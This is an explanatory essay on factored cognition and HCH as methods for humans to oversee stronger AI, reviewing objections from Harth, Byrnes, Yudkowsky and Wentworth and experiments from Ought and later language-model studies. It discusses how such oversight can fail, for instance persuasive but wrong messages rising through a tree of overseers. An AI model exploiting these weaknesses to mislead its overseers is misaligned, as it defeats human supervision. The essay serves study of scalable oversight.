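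One reader of Hubinger's first post argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, they can't behave like the optimal models in the proofs, so safety arguments about optimal models don't apply to them. Hubinger accepted that such arguments don't automatically carry over to real models. He thought researchers therefore needed guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum, but that this wasn't necessarily a problem for the methods themselves. Another reader noted that the analogy fits people only loosely, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

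### Knowing which program to run

The definition of access requires only that some strategy exist for each problem. In the proofs, that strategy is to run a program that solves the problem, with each copy of H doing a tiny part of the work. The tree supplies the time and memory, but H must already have the program, so a tree that can carry out any computation may still be unable to answer every question.

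A comment on Hubinger's first post gives the extreme example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The program runs in constant time and was just as possible in 1700 as it is now, but nobody then could have written it, because nobody had the proof. Another example in the comment is engineers who want to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine. A fast algorithm for this may exist long before anyone thinks of it.

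For some problems, such as Go or factoring, finding a program is easy if the amount of computation doesn't matter, because copies of H can try every possibility. The copies could also list every possible transit system for a city, but they would still have to judge which one is best, and that is the task H started with.

Christiano was asked what a tree of ordinary people could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each. That is more than a billion days of work, or about three million years. He guessed that the tree could do something like going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that the answer depended on the person and that most people were less optimistic. His questioner replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano had already described much the same difficulty, which is that if no copy has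 time to learn the theory, the copies have to write a textbook on it without any one of them understanding it.

A correct program would not show that the tree can be trusted either. Suppose H uses the tree to run a large neural network that recommends transit designs, with each person doing one multiplication. If everyone did the arithmetic correctly, the tree would return the network's recommendation, but no one in it would know the reason for that recommendation. The tree would match the network's ability without supervising it.

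In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano therefore looks for a stronger property, which he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer with this property would know whatever the network had worked out, including any reason to distrust its recommendation. Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH has the property. Theoretical work of this kind continues. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, calls for both formal guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight.

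### Two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, people can answer hard questions through many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking. Stated exactly for HCH, the hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth points out that HCH is a family of trees, one for each choice of person and time limit. The hypothesis might hold for a mathematician with a day but fail for an amateur with ten minutes.

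Harth also stated a version for an idealised form of debate. He defines an explanation of a statement as a list of other statements, together with the claim that if all of them are true, the original statement is true. A debate tree starts with an answer and explains it, then explains the statements in that explanation, and so on, down to the final statements, called leaves. His hypothesis is that every question has a debate tree for its correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. Verifying a leaf means becoming very confident that it is true, and 80% confidence is not enough.

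In the idealised game, the first debater gives an answer with an explanation, and the second chooses one statement for the first to explain further. They repeat this until they reach a leaf, and the first debater wins if the judge can verify the leaf. If the hypothesis holds and both debaters play perfectly, giving the correct answer is a winning strategy.

The two versions differ in who has to find the explanation. If the question is whether 8,051 is prime, a debater can answer that it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The judge can check this by adding 80 × 97 = 7,760 and 3 × 97 = 291. The debate version only requires that such an explanation exists, since an ideal debater will find it. In HCH, no one supplies the factors, so H has to find a way to look for them, such as asking copies to try every divisor up to 89. Harth sets such exhaustive searches aside, because he wants each split to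 make the problem simpler. Without them, HCH would need something to tell H the right split at every step, which would make it much like ideal debate. Harth was cautiously optimistic about the debate version but doubted the HCH version, mainly because good ways of splitting a problem are hard to find.

If HCH reaches the right answer, the record of its subquestions is nearly a debate tree. It may fall short of one because a copy of H can answer correctly on a hunch, whereas a judge has to be confident of every leaf.

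Both versions assume that a question has a correct answer. For a question of value, such as how many demolished homes a faster commute is worth, one could follow Christiano and define the person's enlightened judgment as whatever HCH concludes. The HCH version is then true by definition, so it isn't evidence that the tree judges such questions well. The debate version could still be false. If the first debater leaves out the homes, the second can challenge the claim that the listed points are enough to settle the question. The first must then explain why the faster commute outweighs the homes, and may never reach a statement that the judge can accept with confidence.

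## Whether hard thinking can be split into small pieces

Harth's doubt about HCH is that good ways of splitting a problem are hard to find. This is one of several arguments that a tree of people can't think as well as one expert with plenty of time. The arguments are about ability, so they would apply even if everyone in the tree were honest and wanted to help.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

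The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. Often he couldn't explain how he had found them. A colleague once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers below house x add up to the same total as the numbers above it. The task was to find x and n, given that the street had from 50 to 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on, which solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then it came to him.

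Checking an answer to the puzzle is easy. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and if n is 288, the right-hand side is 41,616, which is 204², so x is 204. Copies of H could find this by trying all 451 street lengths, but they wouldn't learn the general solution that way. One continued fraction that works is the one for √2. Its approximations begin 1/1, 3/2, 7/5 and 17/12, and each p/q leads to (p + 2q)/(p + q). Every second one gives a solution, with p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x. The eighth is 577/408, which gives 288 and 204 again. Anyone who can add can follow this rule, but few people would think to look for it.

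In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu uses the example of Ramanujan to question whether HCH has ascription universality, the property Christiano hopes it has. If it does, HCH should know everything worked out by an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. Zhu accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason why such steps should reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

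One reader guessed that HCH would have to work out how the theorem prover works and then reason the same way. This could take far more effort than running the prover, because people might first have to develop a theory of why its methods succeed. Another suggestion was that HCH could label as problematic any computation it couldn't understand within a set budget. That might make the supervision safer, but HCH would then reject the prover's best work. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that Ramanujan's mind was less unusual than the stories suggest, and that anyone who can imitate modern Fields medallists should therefore be able to imitate him. That would still leave open whether many short pieces of thinking can do what a Fields medallist does.

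Harth replies that insight isn't a separate kind of thinking. People can't observe how they get 40 from 5 × 8 or how they know where a ball will land, either. On his account, people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards, but most of the brain's work is hidden whether or not they can. He calls tasks that a brain can do in one hidden step "cognitive primitives". For a computer scientist, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 may be a primitive, while someone else has to keep doubling from 2.

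When no primitive solves a problem, the brain can produce a smaller problem instead. Given 12 × 17, Harth thought of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend might similarly ask what her hobbies are or what she has complained about lately. Harth concludes that understanding a hard problem already involves splitting it. On this view, Ramanujan's flashes of insight would come from unusually powerful primitives, and the rest of his thinking would use the same kinds of steps as everyone else's.

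This makes insight less mysterious, but Harth recognises that it doesn't solve the problem for HCH. People can't split their primitives, and they develop many of them by working through examples for years, which a copy of H with an hour can't do. Choosing an expert as H would start the tree with a good stock of primitives, but the tree couldn't add many that take long practice.

### A century of thought against an hour

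Harth then compares H, the person at the top of the tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split problems into subproblems. The lone thinker's answers may be poor, but each can suggest a better next question, and a hundred years is long enough for millions of questions. H gets much better answers, because each comes from a whole subtree, but can ask only as many questions as fit into the hour.

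The quality of the questions matters because it depends on how much the person already understands. One of Harth's examples is someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes. They first assume there are only finitely many and look for a contradiction. After some thought, they see that it's enough to take any finite set of primes and construct a prime that isn't in it, which is a less confusing problem.

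In Harth's rough model, each answer increases current understanding by a fixed fraction, c. Starting from 1, understanding after t questions is

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

Suppose each answer increases H's understanding by 10%, and H has time for 60 questions. H's understanding then grows about 300-fold. If the lone thinker gains only a thousandth as much per question, or 0.01%, they still overtake H after about 57,000 questions, which takes 80 hours at five seconds each. These figures are only illustrative, and real progress is much less regular. But if understanding compounds at all like this, a long run of mediocre answers can add more understanding than an hour of excellent ones.

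The model also implies that a copy of H with correct subanswers can answer correctly only up to some level of difficulty. Above that level, an hour is too short to build up the necessary understanding. Adding more levels to the tree doesn't help, because each copy still has only an hour.

H could ask the tree what to ask next, but the advice would be useful only if H wrote down everything learned so far and another copy absorbed it within its own hour. Harth also suspects that finding the next question may be most of the work. When he gets stuck on a problem, he wants a new way to approach it more than the answer to a particular subproblem.

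He concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, leaving aside exhaustive search. He also predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would fail to show that people with at most 30 minutes each, working in a structure like strong HCH, could do something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. Before working through the argument, he would have said 50 to 60%.

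### Leaving the meeting early

Steve Byrnes, who wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, objected to factored cognition for a different reason. In a discussion with Harth, he described the mind as a large collection of small routines that are mostly inactive until a situation triggers them. For example, a programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and Mac because other routines catch the exceptions, such as a file path or a call to a system library. Byrnes compared this to a meeting where someone who tried an idea last week without success sits quietly until a colleague suggests it. In factored cognition, he said, the participants present a report and then leave the room, which means they are not there to object when such an idea comes up.

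Byrnes recommended his essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* as background to this view of the brain. A 2023 note at the top warns readers not to assume he still agrees with most of it, but the comparison with a meeting doesn't depend on the essay's claims about particular AI systems.

The same thing could happen with the transit system. One copy of H estimates the cost of a tunnel and learns that it will flood every few years. The copy adds the cost of repairs, reports only a total and disappears. Later, another copy proposes saving money by putting the line's power supply in the tunnel. The first copy would have objected, but no copy still working on the question has a reason to ask about floods.

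An engineer described a similar problem on their own teams. Ten people could design a more complex device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. This overlap mattered because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer expected the project to collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time.

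HCH avoids part of this problem. All the copies are the same person, so if H knows the exceptions to the Python rule, every copy knows them. But a copy doesn't know what the others have learned since the work began. In strong HCH, the later copy could follow a pointer to the one that studied the tunnel, but it would have to think of doing so. H could make it a rule to show every proposal to every earlier copy and ask for objections. With a thousand proposals and a thousand copies, that would take a million readings. The ideal tree has enough people for this, but a real training run might not have enough compute.

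Training could also supply some of the missing memory. X learns from the tree's answers, so later copies of X can know what one group worked out. For example, X might learn about floods in tunnels from many transit questions. One participant in a related discussion argued that it doesn't matter if the tree fails at an important problem now, as long as the model from the next round does better. But training still can't take X beyond what the ideal tree can do.

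Byrnes called himself "cautiously pessimistic" about factored cognition. When Harth replied that a problem of this kind might still have a solution, Byrnes agreed.

### Could one-day workers invent Hessian-free optimization?

In 2018, MIRI published a critique of Christiano's approach by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, together with Christiano's replies. Christiano had earlier asked him to name a task that such a system couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

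A network learns by changing its parameters, θ, to reduce an error, f(θ). The gradient, ∇f, shows in which direction the error rises fastest, so the network should move the opposite way. Second derivatives show how quickly the slope changes, which helps in deciding how far to move. But a network with a million parameters has a table of second derivatives, the Hessian, with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization works with this table without ever writing it out. To find the table's effect on a direction v, for example, a program can compare two gradients a small distance ε apart:

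∇²f(θ)v ≈ (∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ))/ε

Yudkowsky wanted an example with no simple everyday analogy. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no analogy that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He thought that even if one existed, such a person would be very unlikely to invent it.

Yudkowsky's workers are intelligent but start out knowing only arithmetic, and each has one day, which is enough time to reach algebra. He asked how a system of such workers could invent the method without simply running a program for a general AI that none of them understood. In that case, he said, each worker would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. The complexity results for HCH don't answer him, because in those proofs the copies of H also carry out the steps of a program they don't need to understand.

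In a second example, a neural network plays Go, and its moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump directly to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second network for 200 more steps, and repeats the process. This resembles amplification and distillation. But if the original network's moves would stop improving at some point, repeating the process won't take them further, and the set-up doesn't use wins or losses to measure whether the network is improving. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if what it amplifies could become very smart in the limit.

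Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers. To settle the disagreement, he proposed to "actually run the experiment". Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. He thought existing systems could already do things he considered harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

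Yudkowsky didn't show that no arrangement of one-day workers could succeed, and Christiano didn't explain how workers who each stop at algebra would come to use calculus. Human mathematics isn't much help in deciding between them, because mathematicians build on texts by people they have never met but usually study for years before they add anything. Christiano's offer of a test was therefore reasonable, and Ought's experiments with people were an attempt at one. The exchange also covers whether a system of well-meaning workers would share their values, a separate question from whether it could do the mathematics.

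### What human organizations suggest

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that companies already provide evidence on whether hard thinking can be split into small pieces. They have strong reasons to divide intellectual work well, but in his experience they are bad at it. He called his essay a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions, though he defended its main points at length in the discussion that followed.

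One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer doesn't know what the business needs and the owner doesn't know the law, so Wentworth expects a much better contract from an owner who is also a legal expert. People have faced this problem for centuries, with plenty of money at stake, and he thinks they still have no good general solution. His explanation is that problems rarely divide cleanly. Instructions never capture everything the person giving them wants, and people without background in a field struggle to tell who has done good work in it.

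Wentworth thinks delegation can't remove this last difficulty. If H can't tell a real expert from someone who merely has prestige, H can ask a copy to choose. But then H has to judge whether the copy chose well, and probably lacks the knowledge to do that too.

He also thinks that a large tree would favour persuasive messages over accurate ones. Suppose a copy near the bottom ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the next copy finds the argument convincing, it passes the message on. If one answer in 10,000 were like this, a tree of 1,111,111 copies would contain about 111 such answers. A message from the bottom has to convince six readers in turn. It reaches the top 53% of the time if the chance of convincing each reader is 90%, but less than 2% of the time if the chance is 50%. So even if nobody intends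 it, the messages that reach the top will be unusually persuasive, whether or not they are true.

The calculation treats the six readers as independent, but in HCH they are copies of one person, so a message that fools the first will probably fool the others. Wentworth still thought that copies of himself would watch for such messages and probably not be crippled by them, although he wasn't confident of this and was much more pessimistic about most other people.

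Wei Dai, who writes about alignment and decision theory, doubted that the comparison with organizations holds. Real workers are expensive and have different interests, while copies of one person in an idealised tree share the same goals and provide unlimited free labour. Dai asked why this wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organizations. He pointed out that economists' explanations of why markets and firms are inefficient depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in their models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large firms exist. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought Wentworth was too confident in this argument.

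Wentworth replied that incentives also carry information. Even people with the same goal need to know how many resources each task takes and who did useful work. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where almost everyone seemed to want the company to succeed, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. The price worked because each person could see from it how much a risk mattered to the others.

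Dai accepted that prices can carry information in this way. He added that a tree with unlimited free labour could work out such costs in detail, but that conflicting interests might cause a different problem. The house example supports Wentworth's claim that coordination takes a lot of effort even among people who trust each other. However, the housemates did find a solution, and the example doesn't show that a tree with far more labour would fail to find one.

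Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that copies of a model have a further advantage because developers can design an elaborate set of working rules once and give it to every copy, while the cost of training human staff grows with each person added. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if such rules were what would make HCH work better than existing institutions, they should be central to the proposal, and that testing them on people should be a high priority.

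According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, learning how institutions solve problems analogous to AI safety is one of the things that could change Christiano's mind.

### How little help is enough

Christiano and colleagues needed less from the group than Wentworth's comparisons suggest, since even a 10% gain from ten copies would be enough. If each round of training a model to give the group's answers directly added 10%, 25 rounds would multiply performance by almost 11. A programmer in the discussion of Wentworth's essay estimated from a handful of projects that a team's speed grows with roughly the square root of its size, so a hundred people create value about ten times as fast as one. That would be wasteful for a company but a large improvement for a model trained this way.

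The calculation assumes that each round continues to help, and Yudkowsky's Go network and Harth's limit are reasons to doubt this. When someone said that large companies accomplish more than individuals, Wentworth agreed that people can divide many problems, with assembly lines as the obvious example. But the tree also has to succeed when nobody does a large share of the thinking. If alignment includes even one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial, inefficient help with all the others won't be enough.

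Another participant suggested that HCH could spend 99% of its time looking for such omissions. H could pass the original question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. Wentworth replied that H would first have to know how to make this effort useful. If the teams failed to ask the right questions, and H didn't know what those were either, H wouldn't discover the failure by watching the teams work. His opponent thought that a carefully chosen group of people in the role of H could probably manage, but admitted that nobody could claim to be more than "pretty confident".

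### What longer-lived workers would change

Some of these objections depend on how long each person works and how isolated they are. Workers who stayed for years could learn calculus, acquire new primitives and interrupt when someone proposed putting the power supply in a tunnel that floods. Yudkowsky attributed the one-day limit to the training method, because Christiano couldn't collect enough examples if each took a month. He granted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. Wentworth thought that copies of himself might do well as a society of small teams with forums and rewards for solving problems, though he expected them to refuse to work as a hierarchy. But longer pieces of work are harder for an overseer to check, and the method was supposed to keep the pieces small.

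Harth thought his main argument against HCH didn't apply to debate, where the debaters work out how to split the problem, although the judge would still have little time to acquire new primitives.

Even if people lived longer, they would still need to tell a good answer from an impressive bad one, however they divided the work. Persuasive errors can also spread through any group that passes on conclusions without checking them. The problem with the Go network is more general still, since even one person thinking forever without outside evidence could settle on a wrong answer. Experiments could help, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a society of his copies if they could run them. But it is hard to say what experiment they would run for a question such as how many homes a faster commute is worth.

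## Tests of decomposition with people and language models

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tested factored cognition on people, without machine learning. The later tests with language models are larger and give clearer numbers, but most use tasks that somebody already knew how to split into parts.

### Ten minutes each

In an experiment called Relay, Ought (2018) gave programmers puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. One puzzle on the site is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Each participant worked for ten minutes and then left, passing on notes and code to the next person. They could divide the work however they liked.

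In total, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, which comes to about 47 hours of work. They solved four.

This is a poor result, but its cause is unclear. Some participants couldn't have solved such puzzles alone, however long they had, and Ought had no comparison group of people working without interruption. Newcomers tended to spend their ten minutes trying to make progress themselves when they would have helped more by making the next person's work easier. They also inherited bugs from strangers. One participant recalled spending the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document. The same person did best when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

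A second series of experiments, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. Participants split a question into subquestions, and other participants answered those or split them again. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds per task. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes to answer such a question, but the groups needed at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few.

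Ought concluded that strict time limits made people frantic, and that a limit on how much text each person could read and write, for example 400 characters, would work better. It also planned to save time with "oracles", participants with full background knowledge who would answer the subquestions that everyone already expected could be broken down further. Overall, Ought thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

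They certainly didn't come close to the textbook exercise that Harth bet against. The mechanical side of the project went much more smoothly. An Ought engineer evaluated two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, by asking and answering subquestions. Ought's software could then evaluate every other expression by reusing the recorded steps. But the engineer already knew the procedure, whereas the people with the SAT questions had to invent theirs.

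### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. This test is more directly relevant to supervision, because the participants were checking the work of someone who knew more than they did.

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Even if the claim was false, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges never saw the full review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be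 true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 207 steps in all. Judges who saw only the main claim could not guess whether it was true. Their median probability estimate was 50%, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

They did better with the arguments. At the most favourable setting, stepwise judging accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. That is 69% accuracy, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Simpler arguments, with quotations attached directly to the main claim, led to 65% accuracy. Ought didn't regard the difference between the two kinds of argument as established, and some judges of the longer arguments also had slightly more text to work from.

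The 69% figure overstates accuracy, because Ought chose the setting after seeing the data. Judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, so the result depended on how Ought combined them. Accuracy was 67% when Ought used nearly the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be at least 29%, but only 55% when it used the median and required 75%.

At an intermediate setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the expert arguing against the claim had room for only 200 characters. Ought describes the pattern as one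 in which a claim S looks likely given the quotation q alone, with P(S | q) above 0.6, but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1 once the full text t is included. Often no short extract from t lowers the probability as much.

Another argument concerned a review of a film banned in China. The reviewer, who cared about the film's artistic treatment of history, was pleased that it was reaching audiences despite the ban. The argument wrongly concluded that the reviewer was pleased because the film's political statement was spreading. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and the review contained no sentence that pointed out the gap in this argument.

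At the same setting, 12 true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these failures. In six cases the evidence was indirect. One reviewer, for instance, conveyed that a film was good by describing a series of well-observed scenes, without saying so in any single sentence.

Ought concluded that judging step by step can catch some bad arguments, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of a few steps. It hoped that larger trees, and objections written in the expert's own words, would improve the results. Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited a two-level argument, so the claims favoured the method more than a random selection would have. The correct answers came from one person who had read the whole review, which none of the judges was allowed to do. The experiment could therefore measure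 how well judges working step by step reproduced that reader's judgment, but not whether a group could outperform a single well-informed reader.

### How errors add up

A larger tree gives the group more chances to make mistakes as well as to notice them. Ought points out in its taxonomy that the probability that at least one call to H fails rises with the number of calls, so a method has to amplify reliability along with capability. Christiano calls this part of the problem reliability amplification.

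If a task has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and each step independently fails 1% of the time, the chance of getting the whole task right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

Voting changes this dramatically. If five copies answer each step separately and the majority wins, a step fails only if at least three copies are wrong. To be pessimistic, assume that wrong copies always agree with one another. The probability of failure is

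10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. All 1,000 steps then succeed about 99% of the time.

This works because the copies make their mistakes on different occasions. If every copy makes the same mistake on 0.1% of steps, perhaps because they all misread the word "kids", voting can't correct it. Even if voting removes every other error, the chance of completing the task is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, however many copies vote. If a question misleads most copies, voting lowers accuracy. When each copy is right 40% of the time and the wrong copies all give the same answer, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

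This result is awkward for HCH because the copies are all one person with the same blind spots. Ought suggests another way to gain reliability: keep every answered subquestion open so that later copies can improve the answer and pass the correction up the tree. That would catch slips and hasty work, but not a mistake that H makes every time.

### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost always failed with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small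 OpenAI model, to solve the 20-disk version without a wrong move.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that determines every move. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

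At each step, the program collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the model would complete all the moves about 35% of the time if it required a lead of two votes, and about 99.9% of the time if it required a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

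The pieces have to be small for this to work. If the error rate were 1% per move and each call had to make 1,000 moves, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, and the program would take a very long time to collect three matching correct answers. In the paper's analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The model also made some errors at the same step in separate votes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at one or two steps at most, but the number was much higher before the answers were filtered. Discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format removed some of these shared errors, since such answers usually came from runs in which the model had become confused. One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers at that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end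 and took disk 14, at the bottom, for the top one.

The million-step result is limited evidence about factored cognition, because the researchers supplied both the way to split the task and a strategy that leaves nothing to decide. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. They did not compare their system with a single model given the same amount of computation, and relied instead on earlier failures of models working alone. Yudkowsky's workers, who each carry out one step of a program they don't understand, could do the models' job in this system, and voting would make them very reliable.

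In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model itself had to propose how to break each problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the results. Further calls voted on the proposals and the answers. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% on problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% on those with two six-digit numbers. Here too, Meyerson and colleagues compared the system with a single call to the model, not with one model given equal computation. Long multiplication is also among the best-known examples of a task that can be split into simpler steps.

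### Letting the model choose the split

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model do the splitting on a wider range of tasks. Their program stores the input, which may be a thousand documents, as a variable in a Python session. At first the model receives little more than the input's length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to other model calls with questions about them. The code can store, count or pass on their answers. Ought's pointers work the same way.

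In a 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues report results for GPT-5 with and without sub-calls. Scores are out of 100, and the average cost per question is in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5 reads the input directly | GPT-5 with code, no sub-calls | GPT-5 with code and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a large body of program code | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: facts spread over 1,000 documents | 0.0 (input too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
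| OOLONG: classify nearly every entry in a list, then combine the results | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs: the same, for pairs of entries | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The middle column is the closest the study comes to one model working alone with the same tools. On the first two tests, nearly all the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code, and delegation added three or four points. Delegation added 20 points on OOLONG for slightly more money, and 14 points on the version with pairs for about half the cost. This is some of the better evidence that delegation itself can help, although the sub-calls went to the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so equal cost doesn't mean equal computation. The samples were also small, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in the version with pairs. There is also an obvious way to split the OOLONG tasks,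 because each entry can be classified separately.

The benefit of sub-calls depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, scored 66 on CodeQA without sub-calls and 56 with them. When sub-calls could make further sub-calls, to a depth of three, GPT-5 rose from 58 to 76 on the pairs, while Qwen3-Coder fell from 48 to 32 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and each additional level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of delegation improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level reduced it. Delegation also hurt performance on simple searches. In one of Wang's examples, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5.

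Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a test of long reasoning whose problems consist of subproblems that depend on one another. They ran the model alone, with code and sub-calls, and with the same tools plus hints from the researchers about how to split the problems.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With sub-calls | With sub-calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
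| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The model did far worse in mathematics and computer science when it had to find its own split than when it simply thought the problem through. With the hints, it did better than the model alone in every subject. This fits Harth's claim that finding a good split is the difficult part. The test doesn't show whether the gains in logic and chess came from delegation or from the use of code, because the model working alone had neither. It also doesn't hold computation constant.

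Models can learn to split problems better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recordings of a much larger model working in this way, and its scores on the four tests in the first table rose by a median of 28%. Like H′ in iterated amplification, the small model learned by imitation, but it imitated another model instead of a person. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies how models learn to work recursively. The model opens a separate context for each subproblem, uses only that context while working on it, and returns only the answer. This is very close to weak HCH. Byrnes objected to this arrangement because anything the model produced along the way and left out of the answer is lost.

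### One model with the same budget

A group of models usually generates far more text than a single model, so it may score better only because more thinking took place. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by giving single agents and groups of agents the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Each agent was a language model that worked in steps and used tools. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and working arrangement. In some groups the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The researchers fixed the arrangement, and the models organised the work within it.

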